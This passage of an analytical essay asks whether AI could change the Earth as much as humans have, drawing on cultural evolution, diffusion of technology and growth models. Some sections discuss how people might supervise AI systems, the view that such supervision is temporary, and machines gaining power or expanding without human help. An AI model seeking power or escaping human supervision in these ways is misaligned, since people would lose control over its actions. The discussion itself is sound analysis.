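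Laboratory results are mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups built up more skill, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found otherwise. Participants made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over successive generations of participants only when each saw one person's planes, perhaps because seeing more designs overloaded their memory.

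Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a small population loses its skills, but the broader case for cumulative culture does not depend on it. Vaesen and colleagues dispute what makes culture more or less complex, not whether people build on what earlier generations knew.

### Animals and microbes

The examples of chimpanzees and mice, and of elephants and moths, are evidence against a smooth relationship between intelligence and power, but they do not rule out a threshold. Intelligence may make little difference to a species' power until its members can learn from one another well enough for knowledge to build up.

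A fairly small change in the brain might have been enough to cross that threshold. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* includes the argument that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to design technology or accumulate culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. If so, culture and intelligence are not competing explanations, because accumulating culture takes a particular kind of intelligence.

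Grace also points out that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence, and that elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average. This is good evidence that being clever does not give one person control over others. It is less relevant to what a whole population can do, because people in the same society use the same technology however clever they are.

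Microbes transformed the planet without any intelligence. About 2.4 billion years ago, in the Great Oxidation Event, oxygen in the atmosphere rose far above its earlier level, which was less than a hundred-thousandth of today's. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. At first it reacted with volcanic gases and with iron dissolved in the sea, but eventually the microbes released it faster than these reactions could remove it. The rise in oxygen altered the chemistry of the oceans and land, and much later helped make animal life possible.

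Cyanobacteria show that replication can change a planet without intelligence or invention, although mice and termites also replicate and have had no comparable effect. Replication multiplies whatever each copy does, for as long as the copies can find energy and materials. Cyanobacteria lived on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, which were extremely abundant, and their waste changed the air. In the formula I = P × A × T, replication raised P, while their unusual chemistry gave each microbe a small effect that added up.

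Machines that can physically reproduce might therefore change the Earth a great deal even if they were poor inventors. Copying software alone could not do this, because it does not build new hardware from surrounding materials the way a cyanobacterium builds its offspring. A population that can invent could also change the Earth much faster than the microbes, which took many millions of years, because it does not have to wait for evolution to supply a new process.

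### What AI systems would inherit

Supporters of the argument can accept nearly all of this and reply that AI systems would not start where early humans did. People spent most of their history without writing, science or industry. Developers train AI systems on a large part of what people have written, so a new system starts with more recorded knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime. The long delay before humans changed the Earth shows how slowly culture builds up from nothing, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly AI systems could use existing culture.

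AI systems may also be better than people at sharing what they learn. Carlsmith points out that they are much easier to edit and duplicate than brains, and that information passes between them more easily. Human companies can do far more than individuals, especially when they divide up the work, but their members' abilities still limit them. An organisation of AI systems would not have the same limits. Grace, who raises the culture objection, guesses that AI systems would easily beat humans at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating. If she is right, the objection changes the explanation of human success but doesn't make AI less likely to match it.

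Under Henrich's model, the strongest part of this reply seems to be that programs can be copied exactly. Exact copying removes the losses that come with teaching, so α is zero for any skill a program already has, and no minimum population is needed to keep it. The Polar Inuit lost skills in an epidemic, but these systems would keep theirs as long as one copy of the file survived.

Improving a skill, unlike preserving it, requires some copies to do better than the original. In Henrich's model, the gain depends on the natural logarithm of the number of learners. Going from 7 million copies to 300 million raises that logarithm only from about 15.8 to 19.5. Identical copies may also try the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a million of them could explore fewer ideas than a million different people would. Developers could counter this by training varied systems or giving copies different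 experiences. Henrich designed the model for people learning a craft, so it is only a rough guide to AI, but it shows why preserving knowledge and adding to it are separate abilities.

Inheriting culture would not make a single AI system as powerful as a society. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. A system somewhat smarter than a person would still be one contributor to a very large project. This is a strong objection to stories in which one machine quickly out-invents everyone, but it has less force against the claim about inventive, self-replicating AI, because that claim involves a population of systems.

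### What written knowledge leaves out

Franklin's library did not save his crew, and reading may not be enough for AI either. Much practical ability is tacit, meaning people can demonstrate it but cannot fully put it into words. Today's books probably describe Arctic life far better than Franklin's did, and one that Boyd and colleagues cite has four chapters on sea ice, but a description of a waterproof stitch does not teach the reader to sew one. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* argues that trial and error works best when a society provides a structure for it, such as an apprenticeship.

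AI systems could gain tacit skills in a similar way, by operating robots and watching experts at work. Unlike a human apprentice's skills, those learned by one system could then be copied to others with the same equipment. But the first system would still have to practise in the physical world, and thinking faster would not shorten the season a crop takes to grow.

Some knowledge is built into objects. Grace gives the example of a factory, whose owner benefits from what its designers knew even if they never wrote it all down. A system that had only read about the factory would lack that unwritten knowledge. She thinks AI could probably learn from such sources if people gave it the same opportunities as human workers. Those opportunities matter most for physical reproduction, because machines that had to build their own factories would need the unwritten knowledge as well as the published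 designs.

Institutions are harder to inherit by reading. *Trust and Cooperation* attributes the dramatic changes in civilisation over the past 10,000 years partly to changes in how, and how widely, people cooperate. Banks, courts and contracts allow strangers to work together, but knowing how a bank works does not give an AI system an account. Grace points out that a person's power depends heavily on whether they are a citizen and whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and people may choose not to give AI systems any of these advantages. She expects owners to sell the systems' work and keep the proceeds, so the systems might gain little power.

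Human-level AIs could still have a large effect on the Earth if we count what people build from their designs. Machines that had to expand without human help would find it much harder, because people control the land, materials and energy the machines would need.

Even when a system performs as well as a person, employers may not know how it will behave in the next case. Grace argues that this uncertainty makes AI less valuable and gives employers a reason to prefer people working with simpler tools. A hospital may want years of results before relying on a program, even if a company can copy it in minutes.

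## The view that AI will stay a human tool and change the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral student at Princeton University, expect AI to change the world over decades for several reasons, including caution among employers. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that it will spread through society much as earlier tools did. It does not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Their view is partly a prediction and partly advice, so it could turn out wrong because people ignored the advice.

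Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduce their thesis to the claim that a long chain of causes separates advances in AI capability from changes in society. On their view, AI affects society when people use it, not when developers build it, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. A system that improved its own design would still face the same laws, customers and slow experiments. They add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. This is a significant concession, because self-improvement should make little difference if the important limits are external.

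### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". For example, a program able to run an electrical grid has no power over it until somebody connects the two. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts blog post on their essay, they point out, like supporters of the culture objection, that human power grew while human biology barely changed. They conclude that this power comes from technology, not raw intelligence.

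Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is one more technology, better AI makes people more powerful, and the systems themselves gain only as much power as people give them. They list many ways to limit that power, such as testing systems before release, cutting them off automatically when they misbehave, and giving each one only the access its job requires. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They think market forces will encourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

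Others expect human supervision to be temporary. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, describes a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland. Lifland is a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. He thought people would monitor AI systems only until other AI systems could do it better.

Supervision would limit the size of AI's effect only if it limited how many systems people could run. If one person could direct ten copies, the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's estimate would need 30 million supervisors, at most 1 percent of the world's working-age population. Supervision could affect the speed of change more than its size, because the copies would have to wait while people read their work.

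In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that real power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, not because he reasons exceptionally well. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that powerful people can hire clever ones, and that AI systems could hire both people and other AI systems. oliviahelens also asks how people developed technology in the first place, if not through intelligence.

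That last point is a good one, since the argument from invention and self-replication concerns systems that can invent. The distinction between capability and power still shows that such systems would also need access to money, machines and land. Companies have a strong reason to provide some of that access, because they can't make money from a system that cannot change anything.

### Whose effect it would be

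Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". According to oliviahelens, this is true only because they treat a person plus AI as a single unit, so every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the person.

Chess shows how this way of counting can go wrong. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and argued for years that they could beat the strongest computer alone. According to oliviahelens, the human partner was useless by about 2013. Someone could still have credited the team's wins to human intelligence, though the computer was doing all the work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person playing chess can hardly do better than defer to the computer, but they think few real tasks are like chess, where people are at a disadvantage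 mainly because they calculate slowly.

The opposite way of counting, which credits AI with everything built with its help, is just as misleading. If human-made mass kept doubling every 20 years and every builder used AI to draw up plans, AI could get credit for adding as much mass in two decades as humans had accumulated in all the time before, even if the same buildings would have gone up without it.

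It makes more sense to compare the world with AI to the world as it would have been without it. Suppose human-made mass would double in 20 years without AI, from its 2020 level of 1,100 gigatonnes to 2,200. If people used AI to triple it to 3,300 instead, the difference would be 1,100 gigatonnes, as much as all the human-made mass in 2020. Annual growth would have to rise from about 3.5 percent to about 5.6 percent, which is not far above the rate just after the Second World War. This example illustrates the scale and is not a forecast, because AI has so far mostly affected office work, which uses little concrete.

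By this measure, whether people own and direct the systems makes little difference to the size of the change. Clearing a forest changes the land just as much whether a company or a machine orders it. Ownership matters a great deal for who is responsible and whether anyone could stop the process. It could also affect the size of the change indirectly, because owners stop expanding when expansion is no longer profitable, and machines that expanded for their own sake might not. But AI could meet the standard as a tool if it spread widely enough and raised growth enough, so its spread is the more important part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

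### From invention to ordinary use

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use, as distinct from its invention. Narayanan and Kapoor place a further step, innovation, between the two, and divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. In a World Bank talk that was also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the things that slow it down:

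| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding into the same approaches |
| Innovation: new products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
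| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn from how people use a product. Second Thoughts illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for about 20 years, because each version has to be proven in trials on real roads. Real-world use also exposed problems with a program that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

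"Invention" in this sequence means inventing AI methods, but whatever AI systems invent would have to go through similar stages. Even if a system designed a drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to test it on patients for years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people or organisations, and that societies probably won't let AI developers scale these up quickly.

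Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a central shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. At first, owners could simply replace the steam engine with an electric motor and keep everything else, as the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains. The larger gains came from redesigning the factory. Electric motors worked well even when small, whereas small steam engines were very inefficient, so each workbench could eventually have its own motor, and owners could arrange the machines along a production line instead of around a shaft.

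Factories took from about 1880 to 1930 to replace shafts and belts with motors on individual machines, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The change reduced the energy they needed to drive their machinery and, more importantly, let them produce more from the same labour and capital. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification*, which studied North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that adoption was delayed because manufacturers needed long-distance power lines and banks willing to finance new equipment, and because established firms had already invested in older equipment.

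Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes the present as the first five years of a 50-year process of diffusion. If that is right, AI's full effects would arrive by the 2070s. Even if AI changed the planet as much as humans have since 1950, the change would have taken less time than ours did. Slow diffusion is therefore a good argument against expecting such a change within a few years, but a weak argument against expecting it eventually. Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to predict that far ahead.

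### How quickly people are adopting AI

Few technologies have reached as many people as quickly as ChatGPT. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (Tech.eu, October 2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

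Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but its effect depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. But use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This weakens the earlier figure as evidence of slow diffusion, because one product update removed the obstacle without requiring millions of people to change their habits.

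They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. According to oliviahelens, the survey leaves out companies that build AI into their own software, so it probably misses the heaviest use. It is also more than two years old, a long time in this field.

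How fast AI seems to be spreading depends on which earlier technology it is compared with. Generative AI reached 40 percent of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20 percent within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more and that its owners may have used it for many more hours. In oliviahelens's view, smartphones and social media are closer comparisons, and they took off in years rather than decades.

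Programming is a better test, because AI is good at it and the output is easy to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This shows what a determined employer can achieve, but a code change is only a step towards a product.

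Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan (September 2026), in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The 180 percent figure is a maximum, so the usual gap may be smaller. Still, the gain shrank at each step from writing code to people using the result, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But a 30 percent rise in releases is a large effect for such a young technology.

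The wider economy had changed less. In May, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Even the number and wages of radiologists, who interpret medical scans, were rising, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years.

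These figures are about tools that do parts of a job. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still could not do any job from 2022 start to finish without supervision. If he is right, the figures show how slowly people adopt AI that needs their help, and are much weaker evidence about human-level AI.

### Systems that could do the adopting

Much of the delay in adopting a new technology comes from people having to learn and reorganise. When electric motors arrived, factory owners and engineers had to work out how to redesign factories around them. Human-level AI could do much of that work itself, by studying a company's records, learning its software, rewriting its procedures and answering its employees' questions. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas companies had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies. A firm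 could then take on an AI system much as it takes on a remote worker.

Rapid change also wouldn't require every organisation to adopt AI quickly. Second Thoughts adds that start-ups, countries with few regulations and companies willing to ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete more careful rivals. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones to avoid some of the usual obstacles. The history of electrification gives some support to the point about start-ups. If old equipment held back North Carolina's established manufacturers, new firms without it had one less reason to wait, and the same could be true of companies that start out with AI staff.

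Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many obstacles to rapid change don't depend on how capable the technology is. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although its drawbacks are obvious. Replacing it requires agreement among many organisations, which better software doesn't bring about. In their view, AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints hold back the rest.

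Each side is probably right about some of the delays. Human-level AI would shorten the time people spend learning and reorganising, perhaps to almost nothing in a new software company. It would do less to speed up drug trials, building permits or power station construction. Large changes to the Earth depend mostly on farming, mining, construction and energy, where these delays are longest. AI could therefore take decades to transform the landscape, even if it transforms office work very quickly.

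### Machines that already build machines

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that AI systems building better AI systems would be such a break with the past, because people have always used their latest tools to make the next ones. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the chip-maker Intel as a kind of self-improving superintelligence. Intel's engineers used computers to design faster chips, which gave them better computers for designing the next generation. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got bigger, as happens at most large technology companies.

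Vinding adds that even a company like Intel is a tiny part of the world economy and depends on other firms for its materials, power and equipment, and on customers to buy its chips. A single AI system would be in the same position. Even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. To get more, they would have to expand the whole economy, which people and machines are already working to do.

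Vinding argues elsewhere that better designs would bring limited gains, because most engines and energy technology already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 15 percent could become less than seven times as efficient, and one at 40 percent at most two and a half times. He also points out that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly steady or declined slightly.

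This is good evidence that a feedback loop doesn't have to run away, but people were essential to every loop he describes. Intel's computers did more and more of the calculation, while hundreds of engineers still made decisions at human speed. Those computers could not replace the engineers, whereas human-level AI could do their work. The comparison with one company also fits a single AI system better than a large population of them, because copies could work for Intel, its suppliers, its customers and the power companies at the same time.

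Such a population would still depend on the wider economy but would make up a growing share of it. Vinding's economy of tools that build tools closely resembles the self-reproducing industry in Butler's *Erewhon*, with people still part of it. If AI and robots replaced those people, the economy could expand without waiting for more workers to grow up, but only as fast as its supply of energy, materials and machines allowed.

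## Whether invention and reproduction together make growth accelerate

Intel's percentage growth slowed even though its chips helped design better chips, so a feedback loop doesn't guarantee that growth speeds up. Exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage, has a fixed doubling time. When growth accelerates, each doubling takes less time than the last. Supporters of the argument need a reason to expect invention and reproduction together to make growth accelerate, and their best-known reason comes from economic history.

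### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) described a loop between people and ideas. Every farmer who learns the design of a plough can use that design at once, even though each plough can work only one field at a time. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them.

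The simplest version of the model has two assumptions. One is that the level of technology, A (not the affluence in I = P × A × T), grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population, P:

(1/A) dA/dt = gP

Here g is each person's productivity as an inventor. The other assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. Whenever technology improves, population rises until income per person is back at the level where births and deaths balance. Population can then grow only as fast as better technology lets the same land support more people, so its percentage growth is proportional to that of technology. Together, the two assumptions give

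dP/dt = kP²

where k depends on g and on how much production relies on land. Animals with unlimited food would follow dP/dt = kP and double at regular intervals. With the square, doubling takes 1/(2kP) years, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first took 1,000 years, the next three would take 500, 250 and 125, and the population would become infinite after 2,000 years.

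No real population can become infinite, so the equation has to fail eventually, though it might describe growth well until then. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to past populations and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed they were joking. That date has now passed, and the world's population is a little over eight billion.

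### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested the model on 37 estimates of world population, starting with about 125,000 early humans a million years ago. Over most of history, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population, and each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra growth a year. This relationship would not have existed if technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population. Three other sets of estimates gave similar results. The pattern did not hold for some shorter periods, including the centuries of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death.

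With k set to that figure, the equation predicts that the population would take 95 years to grow from one billion to two billion, another 48 to reach four billion and another 24 to reach eight billion. These doublings actually took about 130, 44 and 48 years. The equation is fairly accurate until the last doubling, which took twice as long as predicted.

The older data are poor. Kremer took most of his figures from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) calls the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted the kind of rising curve they expected. They also seem to have inferred some populations from how many people they thought an economy could support. Using those estimates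 to test the model is circular, because the model assumes that technology determines population.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off jump explains the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. A commenter on his post points out that a theory with several separate phases of growth has more numbers to adjust, which makes it easier to fit to any data. The commenter adds that continuous acceleration is a much better fit for the years since 1500, which have the best data.

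The data would show some acceleration in population growth even if the early estimates were very wrong. The atlas puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC and 900 million in 1800, which implies average growth of 0.046 percent a year. If the earlier figure were ten times too high or too low, the average would still be between 0.026 and 0.065 percent, far below the 2 percent a year of the 1960s. The data cannot show whether growth sped up gradually or in jumps. Gradual acceleration would suggest a general mechanism that AI could restart, while a single jump might have had causes that won't recur.

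A jump in the total can also come from a small group that grows much faster than the rest. The same reply gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and about 10 a year or two later.

### Regions cut off after the ice age

Kremer's other test compares separate regions, so it does not need a long series of population figures. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, just after Columbus reconnected the Old World and the Americas.

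The regions with more people had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be one in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

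These odds make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the regions differed in more than size. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. Kremer also relied on the account of lost Tasmanian tools that Vaesen and colleagues reject. The equation fits the ranking of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. Matching the Old World's population density in 1500 requires a k more than six times the one from the population data, and with that k the equation predicts only about a sixth of the estimated density of the Americas. Population size probably helped technology advance, but data from five regions can't show by how much.

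### Why the loop weakened

Technology can improve at any speed, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Kremer argued that technology would therefore eventually outpace population and raise incomes. Extra income helps more children survive when people are poor, but people have fewer children once they are rich, perhaps because their time is worth more and they spend longer in education. The feedback between population and technology therefore weakened as it made people richer. The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since.

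David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, says that for most of history living standards hardly improved as the population grew. Davidson dates the fall in birth rates in the richest countries to about 1880. Since around 1900, income per person in those countries has grown by about 2 percent a year without speeding up.

Davidson thinks falling birth rates matter more than another possible explanation, that new ideas became harder to find. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating if extra output had kept producing extra people, even with ideas becoming harder to find as fast as they actually have. His inference is reasonable but depends on the models, and he accepts that the cause is uncertain.

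### Workers that investment can produce

AI could restore the loop because companies can buy more computers and robots as soon as they can afford them, and getting richer doesn't make companies want fewer. Davidson imagines robots that can do any human task for less than a person costs. With such robots, more ideas would lead to more output, which would lead to more robots, which would lead to more ideas. This scenario requires more than human-level ability, since AI with that ability may be expensive and may not be able to do physical work.

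Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out how much faster an economy might grow if machines could replace workers. In his model, the annual growth rate is

(a + h × n + c × f) ÷ (1 − K − c)

Here a is the growth of general technology, n is the growth of the human population and f is the rate at which computer prices fall. The other letters measure how much each input contributes to production: h for human labour, c for computers and K for all other capital. He assumed that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. With people doing the work, growth is

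(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 percent

When machines replace people, the 0.25 for labour moves to computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 percent

The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Growth speeds up because computers improve faster than other technology, and because investors can increase the number of machine workers as fast as demand requires. The result depends heavily on how fast prices fall. If they halved every four years instead, growth with machine workers would be about 25 percent.

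This growth is very fast but steady, because Hanson assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of what happens in the economy. In a variation, technology improves with experience of production. Lowering the figure for human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without limit. The model is too sensitive to give a reliable forecast, but it shows how easily steady growth can turn into accelerating growth when production improves technology.

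Hanson also cited his own projection from past growth, whose median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He had warned that the uncertainties were large, but the prediction failed, which is a good reason not to use historical growth curves to predict dates.

### The condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation for new ideas, which most later models use:

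dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they get in one another's way or duplicate work. φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery. When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage each year.

Now suppose that better technology increases the number of researchers, so that L grows as A^θ. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

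growth rate of A ∝ A^(λθ + φ − 1)

The growth rate rises as technology improves only if λθ + φ > 1, where θ represents reproduction and λ and φ represent invention. Invention alone could meet the condition if φ were above 1, but Kremer rules that out because growth would then have sped up far more during the twentieth century than it did.

For example, let λ be 0.8 and φ be 0.5. If the number of researchers doubles whenever technology does, θ is 1 and the total is 1.3. If it grows only with the square root of technology, θ is 0.5 and the total is 0.9. Suppose that technology takes five years to double the first time in both cases:

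| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total 1.3 | 5.0 years | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Total 0.9 | 5.0 years | 5.4 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

Technology keeps improving in both cases, but five doublings, which make it 32 times better, take 17 years in the faster case and 29 in the slower one. The gap keeps widening after that.

Kremer estimated that λ was about 1.2 and φ about 0.4 for humans. If land receives a third of income, his assumption about population makes θ equal to 3, so the total, λθ + φ, is 4. Once extra output no longer leads to extra people, θ is zero and the total drops to 0.4. On these figures, the fall in birth rates was enough to end the acceleration even if people were inventing as well as ever.

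Digital copying could raise θ to 1 without new hardware. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much AI research. Growth then accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, put the same condition differently. Progress accelerates if software doubles in quality more than once each time the total research effort so far doubles. Estimates from past research include 0.8 doublings for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits) and 1.4 for image recognition. They think the chance of acceleration is about 50 percent from software alone, 65 percent from chip design alone, 80 percent from robots and AI building chips, and 90 percent from all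 three together. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future research the task of estimating the condition from data when the loop includes the wider economy.

Physical reproduction makes acceleration easier. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so their number would grow exponentially even if nobody invented anything. Inventions that let them build faster would then shorten the doubling time, and growth would accelerate. According to Davidson and colleagues, output would more than double with each doubling of inputs if robots improved robot technology at all. This argument assumes that machines can make everything they need and that materials do not become scarce faster than invention can compensate.

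Even then, growth could not accelerate forever. Ord points out that each cycle of improvement takes time, because the improved system has to be built before it can help with the next one. If every cycle takes at least six months, for example, growth cannot reach infinity by any particular date, however much each cycle achieves. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. The claim about changing the Earth doesn't require infinite growth, so these limits do little to weaken it.

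### Ideas that become harder to find

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and their colleagues found that research productivity had been falling across much of the economy. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the same is true of most technology, a growing population of AI researchers might only keep progress from slowing.

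Over about 40 years, chip density doubled some 20 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, so each doubling of researchers went with about five doublings of density. This is close to the figure Davidson and colleagues give for hardware research as a whole. At that rate, chip progress could easily exceed the threshold, although the rate is probably falling as engineers use up the easier improvements and approach physical limits.

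Other technology may be much harder to improve. Suppose the number of researchers had to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology improving by 1 percent a year. Growth would then accelerate only if θ were above 3. Software copied onto existing computers has a θ of about 1, which is far too low. Machines that could build more machines might still make growth accelerate, because their numbers could grow much faster than technology improved.

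Davidson makes essentially this reply. His models already assume that ideas become harder to find, and they still predict acceleration if AI can replace human workers, because research effort then accelerates too. The reply is convincing if AI replaces people fully. If people remain necessary, long-run growth could still depend on how fast the human population grows. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds that, in that case, saving more or putting more people into research mainly raises the level of output and has little effect on its long-run growth rate. Growth can also move in cycles if existing knowledge gets in the way of new discoveries.

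### How one slow task limits output

Economists also object that a few tasks might resist automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) consider an economy in which some tasks are essential but hard to improve. Jones has since called such tasks "weak links" because they limit what the whole economy can produce.

Suppose that building a house takes 100 hours, and AI can speed up 90 of them but not the other ten. If AI does its part ten times faster, the house takes 19 hours, and builders can finish about 5.3 times as many houses. If AI does its part 100 times faster, the house takes 10.9 hours, and output rises about 9.2-fold. However fast AI gets, output can't rise more than tenfold, because the ten slow hours remain. If AI couldn't speed up 60 of the hours, the limit would be about 1.7-fold. Near the limit, output can grow only as fast as people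 get better at the slow tasks.

This is a strong objection to endless acceleration, but a limit can still be very high. If AI raised yearly additions to human-made mass tenfold, from about 30 gigatonnes to 300, the extra 270 gigatonnes a year would take about four years to equal the mass of everything humans had built by 2020. With the 1.7-fold limit, the extra mass would take about 55 years. The share of work that is hard to automate therefore strongly affects how fast change happens, but has less effect on whether a large change could eventually happen.

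Growth also depends heavily on whether more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When Hanson reserved some jobs for humans, by leaving the figure for human labour at 0.05, the doubling time rose only from 18 months to 27. In his equation, extra machines can partly make up for scarce people, whereas nothing can replace the slow hours in the house example. Real industries are somewhere in between, and nobody knows where an economy run mostly by AI would be.

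Davidson suggests that companies might redesign their work to avoid a slow task, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors. He accepts that humans could keep doing some tasks because customers want a person, as many would for a carer. But a shortage of carers would slow the growth of measured income more than it would slow mining or construction, which don't depend on them. An economy could therefore change the Earth quickly while its official growth rate stayed modest.

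### What economists expect

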